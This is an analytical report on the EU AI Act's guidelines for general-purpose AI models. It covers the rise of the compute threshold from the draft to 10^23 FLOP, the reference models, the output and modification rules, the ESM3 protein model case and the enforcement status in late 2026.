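In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues propose a more careful version of the benchmark approach. They start with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from research on human intelligence, and narrow them to four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The developer runs its model on questions rated by how much of each ability they demand, and the score for each ability reflects the level of demand the model can handle. Before scoring an ability, the assessor sets aside questions that demand more of some other ability, so that weak arithmetic, for example, does not lower a model's comprehension score. The assessor then combines the four scores and compares the result with a cutoff.

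The authors also recommend tying the levels to human performance. At level 3, for example, about one person in 1,000 could answer. They leave the choice of cutoff to policymakers.

The scores describe what the model can do, which a compute figure does not, and help predict how it will perform on questions outside the test. Given one question that a model will answer correctly and one that it will get wrong, the method's predictions typically give the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time.

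A small developer of a text model would need very little compute for the test. Assuming 1,000 tokens per question and answer, running a one-billion-parameter model on 16,000 questions takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, or around three millionths of the draft threshold. For a team of two or three people, the larger expense is probably staff who can set up the test properly and document the results.

Calibrating the test against people would cost more, but a regulator could do it once for everyone. Burden and colleagues think a few dozen answers to each question would be enough at the lower levels, with hundreds of questions for each ability. Calibration becomes impractical at the highest levels, because confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question requires testing about that many people.

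Models that do not work with text would need their own versions of the questions. A speech model could take a spoken reasoning test, but someone would have to write or adapt it, and a small developer with an unusual model might have to do that itself.

A developer can also estimate compute before training starts and begin keeping the records it will need, but it can test abilities only once it has a model. By then, details of the training data may be hard to reconstruct.

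## Why was the threshold raised to 10^23 FLOP, and what did that change?

The European Commission explained in a footnote to the final guidelines that several of the draft's reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, and that academic groups, research non-profits and other non-commercial developers had trained them for research only. The Commission considered these models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act" and based the new threshold on a different set of models.

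The Commission says in the guidelines that it took into account the consultation replies and input from experts, including the Joint Research Centre's pool, but it doesn't attribute the higher threshold to any of them. None of the five published replies had asked for 10^23.

### The new reference models

The Commission dropped the two reference models with the lowest compute, probably TinyLlama and Pythia-1.0B. It kept the other two and added six, again without naming them.

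| Model | Parameters | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 GPU hours | 10^23 | Yes |
| C (language) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | No |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 | No |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 | No |
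| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | No |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats | 1.5 × 10^23 | No |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 GPU hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | No |

Dropping the two research models was almost enough by itself to produce the new figure. The geometric mean for the two remaining models is about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which rounds to 10^23. The geometric mean for all eight models is about 1.8 × 10^23, but that overstates the compute a one-billion-parameter model needs, because five of the eight have at least 1.5 billion parameters.

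A fairer check separates the amount of data from the size of the model. The geometric mean for the six language models with known token counts is about 14.5 trillion tokens. Training a one-billion-parameter model on that much text would take 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so 10^23 is a reasonable round figure for typical compute in mid-2025. Exactly 10^23 FLOP would correspond to about 17 trillion tokens at that size, and only three of the six models were trained on that many.

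Two of the new entries look doubtful. One is Model H, which has one billion parameters. The Commission estimated its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from GPU hours, assuming 50% utilisation. By the architecture-based formula, the model would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Either the real utilisation was much lower, or the GPU hours included work other than training that model.

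Model G's developer had only 61 billion tokens of distinct text and trained on it 164 times. Those 61 billion tokens are about a fifth of the text used for Pythia-1.0B, so Model G is an odd example of "a large amount of data". Model H isn't included in the check above, and removing Model G would change the result only slightly, to 9.4 × 10^22.

### Does the reason hold up?

The Commission used a view about who should be regulated to help decide how much training makes a model general. But the definition in Article 3(63) does not depend on who trained a model, so a university's language model is as general as the same model from a company. Non-commercial developers may still fall outside the Act under a separate condition, which limits the duties to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

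The best defence of the higher threshold is that the Commission was estimating what developers typically do. Filling the gap in recital 98 requires looking at practice, and the practice of companies is more relevant than that of universities to a law about products on the market. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted 81 models known to have used more than 10^23 FLOP. Industry alone developed 71 of them and academia alone two, while most of the rest came from collaborations between the two. They estimated that training at that scale cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices, which few university groups can spend on one model.

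The 3.8-billion-parameter model is harder to explain, because the Commission kept it as a representative example and then set the threshold above its training compute. The model is probably Microsoft's phi-3-mini, so the footnote's objection to research models does not apply to it.

The Commission can reply that 10^23 is a typical value, so some models will always fall below it. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that misses the criterion still counts if, "exceptionally", it is general and competent enough. But a threshold near the middle of the range leaves many models below it. With exactly one billion parameters, three of the six language models with known token counts would have missed 10^23, so "exceptionally" does not describe such cases well.

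### What else changed in the text

The Commission rewrote much of the test around the number at the same time.

| | Consultation draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of crossing the threshold | Rebuttable presumption | Indicative criterion |
| Outputs | Text and/or images | Language as text or audio, or images or video generated from text |
| Accepted error in the estimate | 5% | 30% |
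| Developer's later work on its own model | A distinct model above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Part of the same model |
| Another company's modification | Fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original model's compute |

The first change affects how a developer argues its case. The final criterion only indicates whether a model is general-purpose, and the European Commission calls it "not an absolute rule" in its FAQ. The Commission doesn't say who has to prove that a model is an exception to this criterion, but at 10^25 FLOP it puts that burden on the provider. The difference makes legal sense because the Act contains a presumption at 10^25 FLOP but none at the entry threshold.

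The final version still contains one presumption, probably by oversight, although Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, concludes that presumptions have disappeared. In the rules on modifications, the Commission describes 10^23 as the threshold for a model "being presumed to be a general-purpose AI model".

### Which outputs count

The new wording affected speech models most. The draft's presumption didn't cover them, but a model that generates language now meets the condition whether its output is text or speech. The European Commission argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives such a wide range of abilities. It considers image and video generators narrower but still flexible enough to include.

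The Commission now also counts code as text, so a large coding model meets the criterion. Its developer can no longer cite the draft's example of a code-only model to argue for an exception.

The Commission did not apply the new wording in all its examples. A model that only sharpens images can't generate an image from text, so it should fail the condition on outputs. The Commission instead treats it as meeting the criterion, but still excludes it for being too narrow. It reasons the same way about a model that fills in damaged parts of a picture.

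The final version gives more examples of narrow models than the draft, including models that play chess, compose songs and produce sound effects, but all of these were trained with 10^24 FLOP. The only example below the threshold is a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which also can't perform a wide range of tasks. That example doesn't help a developer whose model was trained with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and can perform a wide range of tasks.

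### Counting the compute

The larger error margin makes estimates easier to produce but less conclusive near the threshold. A developer could report 8 × 10^22 FLOP when the true total is 1.04 × 10^23 and still be within the accepted 30%. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 therefore doesn't establish whether the model is above or below the threshold. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, but doesn't explain how to classify a model in that range. The Commission's own example of an image generator, Model B, is in that range. The Commission lowered the model's assumed utilisation from 56% to 50%, which reduced the estimate from 1.2 × 10^23 to about 1.1 × 10^23 before rounding. Below 46% utilisation, the model would fall under the threshold.

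The final guidelines count only the compute used for parameter updates towards the 10^23 FLOP threshold, so a developer can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training text. A developer that distils a smaller model from a larger one can also leave out the compute used to train the larger model, which the Commission excludes even from the broader count at 10^25 FLOP. These exclusions make the total much easier to calculate, but they do not answer FIZ Karlsruhe's objection about distillation.

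The standard formula also changed slightly, with P now meaning all the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. The Commission recommends the formula only for some "dense" language models, which use every parameter for each input. Developers of mixture-of-experts models have to count operations more directly, because using total parameters in the formula would overstate them.

### The new threshold for modifications

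Dropping the fixed threshold for modifications was probably the most important change for companies that adapt existing models. The Commission dropped it because it was stricter for companies that modify large models than for those that modify small ones.

A company that modifies a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens now becomes a provider only after training it on about 3.3 trillion more, a third of the original amount. Under the draft, 71 billion would have been enough. Orrick describes the threshold as unchanged, apparently overlooking that the draft set a fixed amount of compute.

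The fallback threshold for companies that don't know how much compute the original model used is stricter. In the same example, the company would reach it after roughly 800 billion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company planning a large modification therefore has a reason to find out the original's compute, which is easiest when the model is openly documented. If the model is closed, the company may have to ask the provider.

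The Commission also removed a draft rule, criticised by Microsoft, that added the original model's compute to the modification's when applying the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The problem partly remains, because a developer that starts from existing weights must still count the compute used to train them towards that threshold.

### Which models left the presumed scope?

The higher threshold most affects models that generate text or images and were trained using 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, such as TinyLlama, phi-3-mini, EngGPT2 and the two largest Pythia models. The draft presumed that these models were general-purpose, whereas the final criterion suggests that they are not.

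Whether a model meets the threshold depends on how much data it is trained on as well as its size. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than eight times the draft threshold but 16% below the final one. Its developer would have to train it on about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach the final threshold. Even below that threshold, it has seven times the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, and can probably summarise, translate and answer questions well enough for someone to argue that it satisfies Article 3(63).

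The number of models that the higher threshold excluded is harder to determine. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues of Epoch AI had found 81 and another 86 that might be. They put the number above 10^22 only at "hundreds", which is too vague to calculate how many models fell between the two thresholds.

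These counts also differ from the number of models whose providers have duties under the Act. They include models from around the world, some of which have not been placed on the EU market, and one company may have developed several. Of the 81 models in the 2024 count, seven were not trained on language or text. The total has almost certainly risen since 2025, because developers keep releasing models above the compute cutoff.

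Many open models still exceeded the higher threshold. In the 2024 count, the public could download 38 of the 81 models, and most of those 38 had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP in training.

### A protein model and the language condition

The condition on outputs can exclude a model regardless of how much compute its developer used. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the threshold. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest.

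However, ESM3 produces proteins, and the Commission almost certainly means human language. Its examples of out-of-scope models include one for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 does not meet the criterion. The draft would have led to the same result, since a protein is neither text nor an image in the ordinary sense.

They argue for including ESM3 on the grounds that the Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict their structure and annotate their function, and other software can build on its results. Whether it counts as general-purpose matters because the Commission can impose the systemic-risk duties only on general-purpose models. In what they describe as a subjective judgement, ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier.

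I think the argument about generality is reasonable, but the danger does not add to it, since Article 3(63) concerns the range of tasks a model can do. Qureshi and colleagues also attribute the published compute figure to the smallest version of ESM3, but it probably belongs to a larger one. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and, they say, trained on 771 billion tokens. By the architecture-based formula, that comes to only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the draft threshold.

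This matters because the smallest version worries them most, since anyone can download it. The larger versions are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety. They propose removing the language condition from the guidelines, but on these numbers the small version would still not meet the criterion. They also propose that the Commission read Article 3(63) more broadly and classify ESM3 directly, which paragraph 20 already allows for.

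### Is 10^23 still the threshold?

The Commission appears to have kept the threshold at 10^23 FLOP. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, gives that figure as current. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date in Mayer Brown's update may not indicate a new edition. The pressure for an update that Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 concerned the 10^25 threshold.

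No enforcement case over the entry threshold seems to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarises an AI Office FAQ. The Office plans to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. The Commission's best-known inquiries so far concern safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents.
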